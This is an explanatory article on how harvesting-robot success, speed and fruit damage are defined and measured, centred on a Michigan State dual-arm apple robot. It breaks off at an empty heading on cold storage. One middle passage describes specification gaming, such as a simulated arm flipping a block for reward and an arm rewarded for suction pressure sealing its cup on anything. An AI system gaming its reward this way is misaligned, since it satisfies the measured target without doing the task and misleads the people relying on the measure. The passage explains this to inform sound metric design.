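# Defining and Verifying Task Success for Autonomous Harvesting Robots

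## What must a harvesting robot get right in a single pick?

A harvesting robot finds fruit on a plant, detaches it and puts it in a container, without a person guiding each movement. Engineers have built them for apples, strawberries, tomatoes, sweet peppers, kiwifruit and other crops, mostly as research prototypes. The main motive is that labour is expensive and scarce. *Towards a Unified Taxonomy of Agricultural Harvesting Technologies* (Torres, D'Oliveira and Duque, 2026) puts harvesting at roughly 30 to 50 percent of total production costs. Machines have taken over little of this work. Apple harvesting, for example, still relied fully on manual labour, which is expensive and hazardous, according to *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* (2025).

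To judge whether a robot harvests well, we first have to define a good pick. Trained pickers follow many small, unwritten rules, which a robot will follow only if its designers build them in.

### Shaking the tree or picking the apple

Some growers already harvest fruit with machines that shake the trunk or limbs until everything comes off. *A Survey of Robotic Harvesting Systems and Enabling Technologies* (2022) calls this bulk harvesting and notes that it can harm the crop. In selective harvesting, the machine first selects its target fruits and then tries to pick those. More automation does not make bulk harvesting selective, since a shaker that steers itself down the row still removes fruit indiscriminately. Torres and colleagues classify harvesting as selective once perception and decision-making begin to control which fruit the machine acts on and where it acts.

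A robot can also select from several fruits at once. The blueberry robot in *CLASP* (2026) works on whole clusters with a soft rolling band, keeping its force high enough to detach mature berries but too low to detach immature ones.

Whether bulk harvesting is good enough depends on how the fruit will be used. *Yield and Labor Time for Mechanical and Hand Harvested Cider Apples* (Brawner, Kendall and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a modified over-the-row harvester in a Washington State orchard. The machine took 5.3 seconds per tree, compared with 229 seconds by hand. It caught 82 percent of the fruit, dropped 9 percent and left 9 percent hanging. Every apple it caught was bruised, and it broke an average of 1.4 branches per tree. Brawner and colleagues still judged the harvester suitable because cider makers press the fruit within days, so bruises hardly matter. A packer of fresh apples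 would reject that crop, so a machine picking for the fresh market has to handle apples singly.

### A robot from Michigan State

*A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026) describes the robot that will serve as the running example. Michigan State University developed it with the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The robot rides on a trailer towed by a tractor, which stops at each tree along the row. An operator then adjusts the platform until the arms face the canopy.

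Two arms then work on the same tree, one mounted 60 cm above the other. The upper arm picks the high fruit and the lower arm picks the low fruit. Each arm is a hollow tube ending in a soft silicone cup. A single industrial vacuum machine supplies suction to both, and valves route it to one arm or the other. A camera that records colour and distance is mounted on the frame, not the arms. A retractable overhead screen keeps direct sun off the scene.

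### One apple through the cycle

To pick an apple on the outside of the canopy, within reach of the lower arm, the robot must first *detect* it. Software searches the colour image for whatever matches the word "apple", draws a box around each match and traces the fruit's outline. Zhu and colleagues tuned the detector to favour finding apples over avoiding false alarms. They reasoned that the robot can never pick an apple it did not detect, while a false alarm leads at worst to a wasted movement. This seems to understate the risk a little, since an arm reaching for an apple that isn't there can still strike a branch.

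Then the robot has to *locate* the apple in three dimensions. The camera measures distance by timing reflected light, and the software calculates the apple's position from that distance and its place in the image. The software then assigns the apple to an arm and queues the fruit nearest the canopy surface first, which lowers the risk of hitting unpicked apples.

The arm *approaches* quickly with its suction off and stops 10 cm short of the apple. The valve then opens, and the cup moves slowly forward for one second to *grasp* the apple. The vacuum needs that second to form a seal, and a slow touch is less likely to knock the apple loose.

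To *detach* the apple cleanly, the robot must separate its stem from the spur. The stem, or peduncle, is the apple's stalk, and the spur is the short fruiting shoot it hangs from, which also bears the buds of later crops. If the stem comes out of the apple, the fruit is stemless, and if the spur snaps off the branch, the tree loses some of its future fruit. Oregon State University Extension warns home growers that pulling downwards can cause either. The Government of Ontario's *Harvesting and handling apples*, a guide for commercial growers, recommends rolling the apple gently upside down on its spur; if it is ready, it usually separates without disturbing its neighbours. The Michigan State robot rotates its cup by 180 degrees, which bends the stem until it breaks and takes less force than a straight pull. It makes the same half-turn for every apple, whereas a human picker can feel resistance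 and change the movement.

The arm *carries* the fruit back while pressure sensors check that the cup still holds it, then *releases* it onto a foam-lined ramp, and conveyors take it to the bin. Once the arm is out of the camera's view, the robot takes a new picture and *moves on*. If the cup never sealed or the apple fell off on the way, the arm closes its valve, returns to a neutral position and waits for new camera data. Each full try by one arm at one fruit counts as one attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

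### What must be true at the end

Suppose the apple is now in the bin. That is the easiest condition to check and only one of several.

| What must be true | Who cares most | When a breach shows |
|---|---|---|
| The apple is ripe enough for its intended use | Grower, packer, eventually the eater | At a taste or starch test, or later in storage |
| It has no bruise | Packer and grower | Up to a day later |
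| Its stem is intact | Packer | At once if anyone looks; any resulting rot appears in storage |
| It is in the bin | Grower and developer | At once |
| The spur and the other fruit are unharmed | Grower | Fallen fruit at once; a lost spur in later crops |
| Nobody was in danger | Workers near the machine | An injury at once; a near miss perhaps never |
| The pick took little time | Grower and developer | By the end of the working day |

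What counts as "ripe" depends on the buyer. Growers pick apples for long storage slightly less mature than apples for quick sale, according to the Government of Ontario. The Michigan State robot tries to pick every apple within reach, regardless of maturity, so the grower makes that decision by choosing when to send it in. This may be tolerable for apples, since Iowa State University Extension advises gardeners that the fruit on one tree is generally at a similar stage. It would not work for a crop that carries ripe and unripe fruit side by side.

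When an apple loses its stem, microorganisms can enter through the wound and rot the fruit, as *Do apples need to be harvested with stems?* (2019) explains. Whether a stemless apple passes depends on the class in which the packer hopes to sell it. The European Union's marketing standard requires an intact stem for its top class, "Extra". The minimum requirements in Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Standard for Apples* (2010), an international reference for the food trade, allow a missing stem if the break is clean and the skin beside it is undamaged.

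Bruises are hard to assess because they appear late and have many causes. The Ontario guide tells growers to leave a full bin where the crew filled it and inspect it layer by layer a day later. Moving the bin first would make the test unreliable, since forklifts and trucks are among the major causes of bruising.

Spur damage takes the longest to have an effect and is the easiest to overlook. A leaf still attached to a picked apple suggests a damaged spur, according to Iowa State University Extension. This early sign is easy to check, but someone has to look for it, and the apple itself may be perfect.

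These conditions do not get equal attention. In *USDA's next-gen apple robot targets 80 percent picking rate*, Renfu Lu, the USDA researcher who leads the Michigan State project, names three measures: the rate of successful picking, speed and fruit quality. Lu also says that growers will not adopt a robot that saves them neither money nor labour, which explains the emphasis. The list is reasonable for a developer, but it omits damage to spurs, fruit knocked to the ground and the safety of people nearby.

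People who want the same machine focus on different aspects of its performance. When Matt Milkovich reported on an earlier prototype in the trade magazine *Good Fruit Grower*, Lu discussed seconds per fruit, while the grower Phil Schwallier talked about how gently the catching frame and bin filler handled the apples.

### Putting a good pick into writing

A *specification* states what the robot must achieve and what it must avoid. *HarvestPoint-ACT* (2026), which tests a robot on a mock canopy, has a clear one. An attempt succeeds if the robot grips the scheduled fruit, takes it off the branch and releases it in the bin. Knocking the fruit off the tree or grabbing a different fruit counts as a failure. The definition leaves out bruising because the fruit is artificial and cannot bruise.

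The Michigan State robot has a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time. Its goal for each arm reads

G(Det → ◇Rel)

where G means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". Det is true when the system has detected an apple and assigned it to that arm. Rel is true when the arm is in its releasing state. In words: whenever there is an apple for this arm, the arm must at some point reach the release step. Further clauses send the arm on to that step only while an apple is attached, and forbid both arms to harvest at the same moment, because they share one vacuum.

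This formula is a good way to coordinate two arms, which is what Zhu and colleagues use it for, but it is a very incomplete description of a good pick. Read literally, it does not require the release of the same apple, so an arm could give up on one fruit, pick the next and still satisfy it. It also leaves out bruises, stems, spurs, ripeness and people. The robot's "safety filter" keeps the arm's joints within their permitted range but does not deal with branches or bystanders. A separate emergency stop reacts when a joint's position sensor stops sending readings or its readings jump. Both are worth having, but neither would detect a hand in the way.

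*Verification* means checking by measurement or test that the robot has met the specification. Even the simplest condition, that the fruit has been picked, can be hard to verify. Krueger, Rosette and Davidson (2026) report in *An analysis of sensor selection for fruit picking with suction-based grippers* that harvesting robots often cannot reliably detect it. Checking for a bruise requires waiting a day. Checking the spur may require waiting a season or having a person inspect the branch.

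Developers often use a *proxy metric*, an easier measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. Red colour is a proxy for ripeness, but a poor one for Red Delicious, which often turns red before it is mature. Pressure in the suction tube is a proxy for whether an apple is on the cup. Human pickers work under proxies too. Piecework pays them for the amount they pick, rather than the condition of the fruit. The Government of Ontario warns that this encourages speed and all too often increases bruising, so growers who use piecework for fresh fruit need to supervise pickers strictly.

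A *side effect* is harm done in pursuit of a task but not counted by the success measure. The standard account comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its path. Similarly, if a harvesting robot is scored only on apples in the bin, breaking spurs does not lower its score. A designer can add a penalty for broken spurs, but the score would still omit damage to neighbouring apples, branches, trellis wires and anything else nobody thought to list.

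Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind (2020), defined *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but it earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task, and recommends logging the real task measures separately from the reward. A harvesting arm rewarded for suction pressure could similarly learn to press its cup against anything that makes a seal.

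*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a flawed score from a flawed environment. The suction example has a flawed score. A simulated orchard would be a flawed environment if a programming error made its fruit come loose at the slightest touch. A robot trained there could learn a picking motion that fails on real trees. The remedy is to change what earns the reward in the first case and to repair the simulation in the second.

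The Michigan State robot coordinates its arms using written rules, not behaviour learned from reward, so it will not discover a trick of this kind by itself. Its developers, even with good intentions, can still end up improving the measured success rate instead of the harvest. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a later version could estimate the chance of success for each apple and skip those behind heavy leaves. This would avoid wasted attempts and may well be sensible, but it could also raise the success rate without putting any more apples in the bin, and a person would have to come back for the skipped ones.

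## How are successful picks and picking speed counted?

Harvesting papers use at least three success rates. Each divides the number of fruit picked by a different quantity, so skipping difficult apples can make a robot look better or worse, depending on which rate its developers report.

### Three success rates

The *per-attempt success rate* treats every try separately, so a second try at the same apple adds another attempt:

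per-attempt success rate = successful picks ÷ attempts

The *per-fruit success rate* forgives retries. An apple that comes off at the third try counts as one fruit attempted and one fruit picked:

per-fruit success rate = fruit picked in the end ÷ fruit attempted

The *harvest success rate* also takes in the ripe fruit that the robot never tried:

harvest success rate = ripe fruit picked ÷ all ripe fruit in the canopy

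Suppose a tree has 100 ripe apples. The robot tries 60 of them and picks 45 on the first try. It tries the other 15 once more and picks 6 of them. It has now made 75 attempts and picked 51 apples.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per-attempt success rate | 51 ÷ 75 | 68% |
| Per-fruit success rate | 51 ÷ 60 | 85% |
| Harvest success rate | 51 ÷ 100 | 51% |

A developer could honestly call any of these "the success rate". A grower will probably care most about the harvest success rate, because they have to send someone back for the other 49 apples.

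Retries can raise the per-fruit success rate while lowering the per-attempt rate. Without retries, the robot would have picked 45 of 60 apples, or 75 percent by either measure. Retrying the other 15 added six apples, which raised the per-fruit rate to 85 percent but lowered the per-attempt rate to 68 percent. A team that tuned its robot only to maximize the per-attempt rate would therefore turn retries off.

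Skipping is harder to judge, because it can avoid useless attempts but can also leave pickable fruit behind. Nine of the 60 apples never came off. If the robot could recognise and skip those nine, it would pick the same 51 apples in 57 attempts instead of 75. The per-attempt rate would rise to 89 percent and the per-fruit rate to 100 percent. If it instead skipped all 15 apples that did not come off at the first try, both rates would be 100 percent, but it would pick six fewer apples. Only the harvest success rate would reflect that loss, falling from 51 to 45 percent.

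### A robot that declines to try

A real example is the strawberry-picking system described in *UNCLE-Grasp* (2026), which decides whether to attempt each fruit. From a partial view of a strawberry, it generates 20 guesses at the fruit's full shape and scores how firmly the gripper could hold each one. It subtracts a multiple of the scores' spread from their average and reaches for the fruit only if the result is above zero. The developers tested the system in simulation and on an indoor robot with plastic strawberries. To their credit, they report the share of fruit the system attempted, its success rate on those attempts, and the share of all fruit that it picked.

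In one simulated test, the developers hid about 7 percent of each strawberry's surface and gave each version of the system 50 strawberries. The version with an uncertainty check attempted 28 percent of the fruit and succeeded every time, picking 14 strawberries. The version without the check attempted 86 percent and succeeded on 78 percent of those, picking 33 strawberries, or 66 percent of the total.

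*UNCLE-Grasp* argues that the higher success rate per attempted fruit suggests the system mainly rejects unreliable targets, not safe ones. These figures suggest the opposite, since the bolder version picked 19 more strawberries under the same conditions. The system's caution doesn't match difficulty very closely either. With about 87 percent of the surface hidden, it attempted 86 percent of the fruit, three times as many as when it could see nearly everything. The developers explain that when the software sees so little of a strawberry, it falls back on a standard shape, which tends to look easy to grip. In that test, the system did beat the bolder version, picking 74 percent of all the fruit against 68 percent. Being selective can therefore increase the number of fruit picked, but the success rate among attempted fruit doesn't show whether it has.

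In *OrchardBench*, Munn (2026) reports a similar gap for a simulated apple-harvesting robot. The robot succeeds on about 40 percent of the fruit it detects but harvests only about an eighth of the fruit within its reach.

### What counts as a pick

Developers also disagree about what to count as a success. *Force Sensor-Based Picking Pattern Analysis and Two-Jaw Gripper Design for Cherry Tomato* (2026), which reports at least 50 autonomous attempts in a greenhouse in Abu Dhabi, counts fruit that the robot successfully detaches. Read literally, this definition would include a tomato that then falls on the floor. *HarvestPoint-ACT* uses a stricter definition that requires the fruit to reach the bin.

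That difference can be very large. *HarvestPoint-ACT* also records how often the gripper reaches the chosen fruit. Its method did so in 92 percent of attempts and completed the pick in 88 percent. Four other methods reached the right fruit in 76 to 84 percent of attempts but never completed a pick.

### Fifty robots and not many numbers

Bac, Van Henten and colleagues (2014), in *Harvesting Robots for High-value Crops*, tried to put such results on a common footing. They reviewed 50 robots from three decades and split the harvest success rate into two parts. Localization success is the share of all ripe fruit that the robot locates. Detachment success is the share of those located fruit that it then harvests. Multiplying them gives the whole:

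harvest success rate = localization success × detachment success

Measuring how many fruits a robot locates and how many of those it harvests shows at which step it misses fruit. For example, one melon robot located 94 percent of the ripe melons and harvested 92 percent of those, for a harvest success rate of 86 percent. Its project was the only one of the 50 to report every quantitative indicator the reviewers wanted.

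Their averages look authoritative until one checks how many robots stand behind each.

| Indicator | Average | Robots with a figure |
|---|---|---|
| Localization success | 85% | 19 |
| Detachment success | 75% | 20 |
| Harvest success | 66% | 11 |
| Fruit damage | 5% | 10 |
| Peduncle damage | 45% | 3 |
| Cycle time | 33 s | 28 |

The cycle times ranged from 1 to 227 seconds. The 1-second time belongs to a kiwifruit robot whose hardware Bac and colleagues single out for praise. However, they mark that time as "unit unclear" in their table and list no success or damage rate for the robot.

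Only six projects reported how many attempts their robots made, and the average was 1.7 attempts for each fruit detached. This figure is the reciprocal of the per-attempt success rate, so 1.7 corresponds to roughly 59 percent. The robot in the invented example needed about 1.5 attempts per fruit.

Bac and colleagues concluded that performance had not improved in three decades and that none of the 50 robots had reached the market. The second finding was well supported at the time, but the first is less so, because the harvest success rates come from one robot in the first decade, six in the second and four in the third. Detachment success, which more projects reported, did show an upward trend. A fairer conclusion would be that researchers had not measured performance well enough to know whether it had improved.

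A 2022 review covered 47 robots, nearly all from the previous two decades, and focused on three indicators: harvest success rate, cycle time and damage rate. Reporting had improved somewhat. Harvest success rates were available for 28 of the robots, and several machines for apples, tomatoes and cucumbers exceeded 80 percent. Damage rates were available for only 13 robots.

That review also warns that "successfully harvested" fruit may include damaged fruit, which makes the two rates awkward to combine. Suppose a robot locates 90 of 100 ripe apples, picks 80 and has a damage rate of 10 percent. In that review, the damage rate is a share of the located fruit, so the robot has damaged nine apples. If all nine are among the 80 it picked, the robot's success rate is 80 percent but the grower gets only 71 sound apples.

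### Two Michigan State results that look the same

In autumn 2024, the Michigan State team tested the previous version of its apple robot, with side-by-side arms, in two commercial orchards in Michigan. *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* reports success rates of 80.7 and 79.7 percent. Zhu and colleagues report that a year later the newer robot, with one arm above the other, scored 80.0 percent in Washington State. These headline rates alone show no improvement.

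The team had changed how it counted successes, though. The earlier figures are per-fruit rates, so an apple that came off after several tries counted as one success. The newer figure is a per-attempt rate over 1,738 attempts. The earlier paper gives enough detail for a rough conversion between the two.

| Earlier robot, 2024 | Orchard 1 (Gala) | Orchard 2 (Fuji) |
|---|---|---|
| Apples attempted | 322 | 285 |
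| Picked at the first try | 222 | 201 |
| Picked after two or more tries | 38 | 26 |
| Never picked | 62 | 58 |
| Per-fruit success rate | 80.7% | 79.7% |
| Share of attempted apples picked at the first try | 69% | 71% |
| Highest possible per-attempt success rate | 72% | 73% |

The last row needs explanation because the total number of attempts is missing. Each apple in the "two or more" row took at least two attempts, and each apple that stayed on the tree took at least one. In the first orchard, the robot therefore made at least 222 + (2 × 38) + 62 = 360 attempts to pick 260 apples, so its per-attempt success rate was at most 72 percent.

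When successes are counted the same way, the newer robot did better by at least about 7 percentage points. Some of this difference may not be due to the robot, since it picked Nicoter and Envy apples in a different state, from trees of partly different shapes. But there still seems to be a gain, which the matching headline figures don't show.

The earlier paper also reports that 85 and 89 percent of the successful picks came at the first try, but first-try picks were only 69 and 71 percent of the apples the robot tried to pick. A per-fruit rate also leaves out some failures. A video review of the same field trials lists 207 failures in which leaves or branches obscured the fruit, although only 120 attempted apples stayed unpicked. Some of the 207 may be apples that the robot never located, and others are probably repeated failures at the same fruit.

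Zhu and colleagues later mislabeled these results, describing 80.7 and 79.7 percent as the rates for the earlier robot's two arms. The original table lists them as the rates for the two orchards. A reader relying on the later paper might mistakenly compare them with the rates for the newer robot's arms, which are 79.7 percent for the lower and 80.4 percent for the upper.

A practical advantage of counting attempts is that it doesn't require tracking individual apples. The newer robot's software locates the apples anew in each picture and treats two detections within 10 cm of each other as the same fruit. If a failed grab leaves an apple hanging more than 10 cm from where it was, the software may register it as a new one. A per-fruit rate that relied on this tracking would then count two apples attempted instead of one.

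### Which trees made it into the result

The Washington trials covered about 250 trees in four sessions. Zhu and colleagues selected 195 harvesting positions, each normally one tree, for the evaluation. They left out the rest because they were still calibrating the system or adjusting its parameters there.

Excluding tuning positions is reasonable for a prototype, because results from a half-calibrated robot are a poor guide to what the finished one can do. But the paper gives no results for the excluded positions, so the reader has to trust that the team chose them without regard to how well the robot did there. If the robot made as many attempts per tree at the roughly 55 excluded positions as elsewhere, and succeeded in 60 percent of them, the overall success rate would be about 76 percent instead of 80. The 60 percent is invented, and the true figure could be higher or lower. The team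 could resolve this doubt by publishing the totals with and without these positions, or by setting a rule before the session for when tuning ends and testing begins.

### Is 80 percent a lower bound?

Zhu and colleagues call their 80.0 percent a "conservative lower bound" on the effective success rate per apple, because it gives no credit for retries. For the apples that the robot attempted, they are right, and the proof is short. Let S be the number of successful picks, A the number of attempts and F the number of different apples attempted. The robot makes at least one attempt at each of those apples, so A cannot be smaller than F. Dividing S by the larger number gives the smaller result:

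S ÷ A ≤ S ÷ F

The per-fruit rate must therefore be at least 80.0 percent. Attempts at apples that aren't there only strengthen the argument, because they increase A without adding a real fruit.

The argument fails if "per apple" means per ripe apple on the tree. The number of ripe apples, R, includes those the robot never tried to pick, so it can be larger than A. In the invented example, the per-attempt rate was 68 percent, 17 points above the harvest success rate of 51 percent, so it was not a lower bound.

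The Michigan State robot may leave an apple untried for at least two reasons. First, the detector may miss it. On the team's labelled photographs from Michigan, the detector found 81 percent of the apples after filtering. If it did no better in the orchard, a robot that picked every apple it detected would pick only 81 percent of those in view. This is a rough estimate, because the real robot takes a new picture after each pick, which may reveal fruit that was hidden before. Second, the apple may hang outside the reach of both arms, in which case the software discards it as a target.

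The software also stops trying to pick an apple after repeated misses. Those apples still count as failed attempts, so they do not invalidate the proof. But the per-attempt rate then depends partly on how many misses the software allows, which has little to do with how well the robot picks.

Zhu and colleagues do not report how many ripe apples the trees carried, so their robot's harvest success rate is unknown. To find it, someone would have to count the ripe apples on each tree before picking, or count those left on the tree and on the ground afterward. This is tedious, which may be why so few teams do it.

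### When the clock starts and stops

*Cycle time* is the average time for one pick, but studies again differ in what they include. Bac and colleagues count the time spent judging ripeness, locating the fruit, detaching it, carrying it away and moving the robot to the next fruit, plus any time lost on failed attempts. Many studies count fewer of these steps. In the 2022 review, some cycle times left out recognising the fruit and others left out moving from one fruit to the next, while one included driving the whole platform.

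Recent papers still measure cycle time differently. *Force Sensor-Based Picking Pattern Analysis and Two-Jaw Gripper Design for Cherry Tomato* measures it from the gripper's approach to the release of the fruit, which excludes the time the robot spends finding the tomato. *HarvestPoint-ACT* starts timing earlier, when detection begins, but averages only successful attempts, so the four competing methods that never succeeded have no cycle time.

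Averaging over successes hides a cost that is easy to estimate. If failed attempts take about as long as successful ones, then

time per picked fruit = time per attempt ÷ per-attempt success rate

*HarvestPoint-ACT* reports 21.5 seconds and an 88 percent success rate, so the robot would need about 24 seconds for each fruit it delivers. Accounting for failed attempts increases the time modestly here, but would double it for a robot that fails half the time.

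The Michigan State papers contain six different times that a hurried reader could mistake for one another.

| Time | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 8.29 s | One arm's cycle, earlier robot | Orchard |
| 5.97 s | Both arms together, per attempt, earlier robot | Orchard |
| 5.29 s | Both arms together, per attempt, earlier robot | Indoor test |
| 2.25 s | Both arms together, per apple, earlier robot | Calculation that assumes every attempt succeeds |
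| 7.53 s | One arm's cycle, newer robot | Orchard |
| 3.65 s | Both arms together, per attempt, newer robot | Indoor test without fruit |

Most of the difference between the newer robot's 7.53 seconds and its indoor figure of 3.65 seconds comes from counting two arms together, not from faster picking. If two arms work in parallel and each needs 7.3 seconds per attempt, the machine as a whole completes an attempt every 3.65 seconds.

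The indoor test also involved no picking. Zhu and colleagues gave the arms nine sets of 11 to 20 simulated apple positions. The arms went through the full picking cycle whether or not anything was there, and the team did not score attachment. The test measured how much time the arms lose by sharing one vacuum source. Each attempt took 6.44 seconds when the arms took strict turns, 3.52 seconds with a separate pump for each arm, and 3.65 seconds with a shared pump and the new scheduling. Fixed positions suit this comparison because every arrangement faces the same targets. The result shows that sharing a pump adds very little time with the new scheduling, but 3.65 seconds is the time per attempt and doesn't establish how often the robot can pick an apple.

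In an orchard, one arm may run out of apples while the other still has several, and neither works from a prepared list of targets. The earlier robot needed 5.29 seconds per attempt indoors and 5.97 in the orchard, which is 13 percent more. If the newer robot slowed by the same proportion, it would need about 4.1 seconds per attempt. At a success rate of 80 percent, that would be a little over 5 seconds per picked apple. This is a rough guess, since Zhu and colleagues report no orchard time for both arms together.

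Zhu and colleagues report that one arm's cycle in the orchard became 9 percent shorter, falling from 8.29 to 7.53 seconds, and they credit mainly the smoother motion control. But they had run the earlier robot's arms at 60 percent of their maximum speed to protect the canopy, and they ran the newer ones at 95 percent of capacity. The two percentages may not be strictly comparable, because the motors and the motion planner had also changed, but the higher setting is still an obvious alternative explanation for at least part of the gain. The new arrangement of the arms would tend to lengthen the cycle, because each arm has to travel further to release its apple.

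The 7.53-second cycle time also comes from 916 cycles at the 95 percent setting, while the success rate covers all 1,738 attempts. On one of the four days, the team harvested some fruit at 60 percent of capacity to compare the damage. The speed and the success rate may therefore describe slightly different operations, and a success rate for the 916 timed cycles alone would help.

### Why a fast arm need not mean a fast harvest

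*Throughput* is the amount of fruit that the whole machine delivers per unit of working time:

throughput = fruit delivered ÷ total working time

Total working time includes what cycle time usually omits, such as driving to the next tree, lining up the platform, changing a full bin and clearing a fault. Picking speed also doesn't rise in proportion to the number of arms. The earlier Michigan State robot took 8.29 seconds per attempt with one arm and 5.97 with two, a reduction of 28 percent, whereas splitting the work perfectly between the arms would have halved the time. A strawberry robot in the 2022 review went from 6.1 to 4.6 seconds per fruit with a second arm, a similar reduction.

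Stops between trees affect hourly output at least as much. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that positioning the newer robot by hand at each tree "inherently limits throughput". They do not report how long this takes, so this estimate assumes 30 seconds to drive to the next tree and line up. In Washington the robot averaged 8.9 attempts per stop, which at 80 percent success gives about 7 apples. At the indoor pace of 3.65 seconds per attempt, picking would take about 33 seconds. Each tree would then take about 63 seconds in total, and the robot would pick about 410 apples an hour. Simply dividing an hour by 3.65 seconds would give almost 1,000.

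In this example, doubling the speed of the arms would raise throughput by only about 35 percent, because the tractor would take as long as before. Having more fruit within reach would also raise throughput. The robot made about 15 attempts per stop on the Envy trees, compared with about 8 on the Nicoter trees, though it visited only 29 Envy trees. With the same arms and the same 30 seconds between trees, 15 attempts per stop would give roughly 510 apples an hour. Throughput measured in one orchard therefore depends on how much fruit its trees carried.

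Skipping difficult apples can also raise throughput. If the Michigan State robot left heavily hidden apples alone, as Zhu and colleagues propose, its arms would spend more time on fruit that comes off easily. A robot that took only the easiest apples from each tree might pick more per hour than a thorough one, as long as its stops were short.

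## How is damage to the picked fruit measured?

Throughput includes bruised apples as well as sound ones, so measuring how much saleable fruit a robot delivers requires inspecting what it picked. The result depends on which kinds of damage inspectors look for and how long after picking they look, so a figure such as "5 percent damage" means little without both details. A *damage rate* is the share of picked fruit that has a stated kind of damage at a stated time of inspection.

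### Ways to spoil a fruit

A *bruise* is crushed flesh under skin that may look untouched. The crushed cells leak, and their contents slowly turn brown as they react with oxygen, so a fresh bruise can be invisible. Bruises put buyers off. They can also lead to mould that spreads to neighbouring fruit, according to *ANGEL* (Patel, Vazquez Pantoja and colleagues, 2025). The review *Damage–Safety Trade-Offs in the Transition of Apple Harvesting Methods* names gripper pressure and collisions as the usual causes when a robot bruises an apple, and also lists suction marks.

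A *puncture* breaks the skin, so the fruit loses water and fungi can get in. *Abrasion* is scraping of the surface, which can happen when the fruit slips in the gripper or rubs against a branch. It often looks worse than it is, but scraped skin also loses water faster.

A stem that comes out leaves a wound where rot can start, but a stem left too long on an apple can pierce the next one in the bin, which is why growers of soft-skinned varieties such as Honeycrisp and Fuji have the stems clipped. Mangoes keep best with a stub of about 1.5 cm, and avocados with about 1 cm. "Stem intact" is therefore too vague a requirement for some crops.

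Soft fruit can also lose firmness without any visible mark. Postharvest.biz describes experiments in which researchers dropped blueberries 60 cm to imitate rough harvesting and handling. Berries of the cultivar 'Star' that were left on the bush for an extra week and then dropped were 70 to 100 percent softer during 14 days of cold storage. The cultivar 'Sweetcrisp' was less sensitive to the extra week. The harm from the same drop can therefore vary widely, and a test on the day of picking would miss much of it.

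Blackberries can also develop red drupelet reversion, in which some of the small beads that make up the berry turn from black back to red after picking. *Berry Twist* (2024), which presents a soft blackberry gripper, cites a survey in which consumers preferred berries without it because they mistook the red for a sign of unripeness.

These kinds of damage are hard to combine into one measure. *Next-Generation Harvester Technologies* cites a study of Korla pears in which different kinds of damage sped up decay in different ways. Light scrapes on ten percent of the fruit are a much smaller loss than punctures on ten percent, but both would give the same combined damage rate.

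### What an apple inspector looks for

The USDA sorts fresh apples into grades, which help set the price. *United States Standards for Grades of Apples* (2002), in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), limits bruise size, assuming an apple three inches (76 mm) across.

| Grade | Deepest bruise allowed | Widest bruise allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra Fancy | 3.2 mm | 15.9 mm |
| Fancy and No. 1 | 4.8 mm | 22.2 mm |
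| Utility | 9.5 mm | 28.6 mm |

USDA's *Shipping Point and Market Inspection Instructions for Apples* (2005) tell inspectors to disregard small bruises from proper handling unless there are very many, and not to hold fruit at angles to the light to search for more. An Extra Fancy apple can therefore have a bruise. This is sensible for trade, since few shoppers inspect apples that closely, but it makes the grade an imprecise way to compare grippers.

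The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 85/2004* (2004), an older version of the European apple standard, allowed 1 cm² of slight bruising without discolouration in Class I, its second-highest class. A bruise at the American Extra Fancy limit covers about 2 cm², so an apple with that bruise could have kept the top grade in the United States but missed Class I in Europe.

The rules for broken skin are stricter. The three best US grades allow none, and inspectors score any unhealed break, however small, as serious damage. They treat stem punctures separately, counting one as ordinary damage on an apple packed in a tray. For apples in bags or bulk, an extra 10 percent of the fruit may have a single stem puncture.

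The grade applies to a whole lot, not to each apple. Up to 10 percent of the apples in an Extra Fancy lot may fail to meet the grade's requirements, including at most 5 percent with serious damage and at most 1 percent with decay or internal breakdown. Deterioration in storage or transit affects the fruit's "condition" but not its grade. A grade therefore describes apples at about the time of packing and is a poor guide to how they will look a month later.

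The federal standard required apples to be "carefully hand-picked" until USDA (2002) deleted the phrase. *Oregon Grades*, in the Oregon Administrative Rules, still includes the phrase in its definition of Oregon Extra Fancy, so on a literal reading even a flawless apple could not qualify if a robot picked it.

### The Michigan State apples on the day of picking

Zhu and colleagues ran two damage tests on their apple robot. In the first, they graded apples from Michigan orchards immediately after harvest. The robot picked one group. People picked the other by hand and then sent it through the robot's conveyors and bin filler, a condition the team calls "platform". Both groups went through the same equipment after picking, so any difference in damage should come from the picking.

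| Variety and condition | Apples | Extra Fancy | Fancy | Downgraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EverCrisp, platform | 150 | 146 (97.3%) | 4 | 0 |
| EverCrisp, robot | 147 | 144 (98.0%) | 3 | 0 |
| Pink Lady, platform | 149 | 147 (98.7%) | 2 | 0 |
| Pink Lady, robot | 150 | 127 (84.7%) | 21 | 2 |

Across both varieties, 271 of the 297 robot-picked apples (91.2 percent) were Extra Fancy, the top grade, compared with 293 of the 299 platform apples (98.0 percent). The robot did no measurable harm to the grade of EverCrisp, but about one more Pink Lady apple in seven fell below Extra Fancy than among the platform apples.

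Chance alone probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one in Pink Lady. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this variety is more sensitive to suction and twisting forces. That is plausible, and recording where each apple was marked would help to check it, since a suction cup should leave marks where it touched the fruit.

The 91.2 percent depends heavily on the mix of varieties, which happened to be about half and half. With 8.8 percent below grade, the combined robot-picked apples would have met the 10 percent tolerance for an Extra Fancy lot. The Pink Lady apples alone would have failed, with 15.3 percent below grade, so the combined figure is a poor guide for a grower of that variety. Packers normally sort their fruit, so the practical result would be more apples sold at a lower grade, not a rejected truckload.

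Immediate grading also tends to miss bruises that have not yet browned. This affects both groups, but if the robot causes more of these bruises, the real difference in damage is larger than the measured one.

### After a month in cold storage

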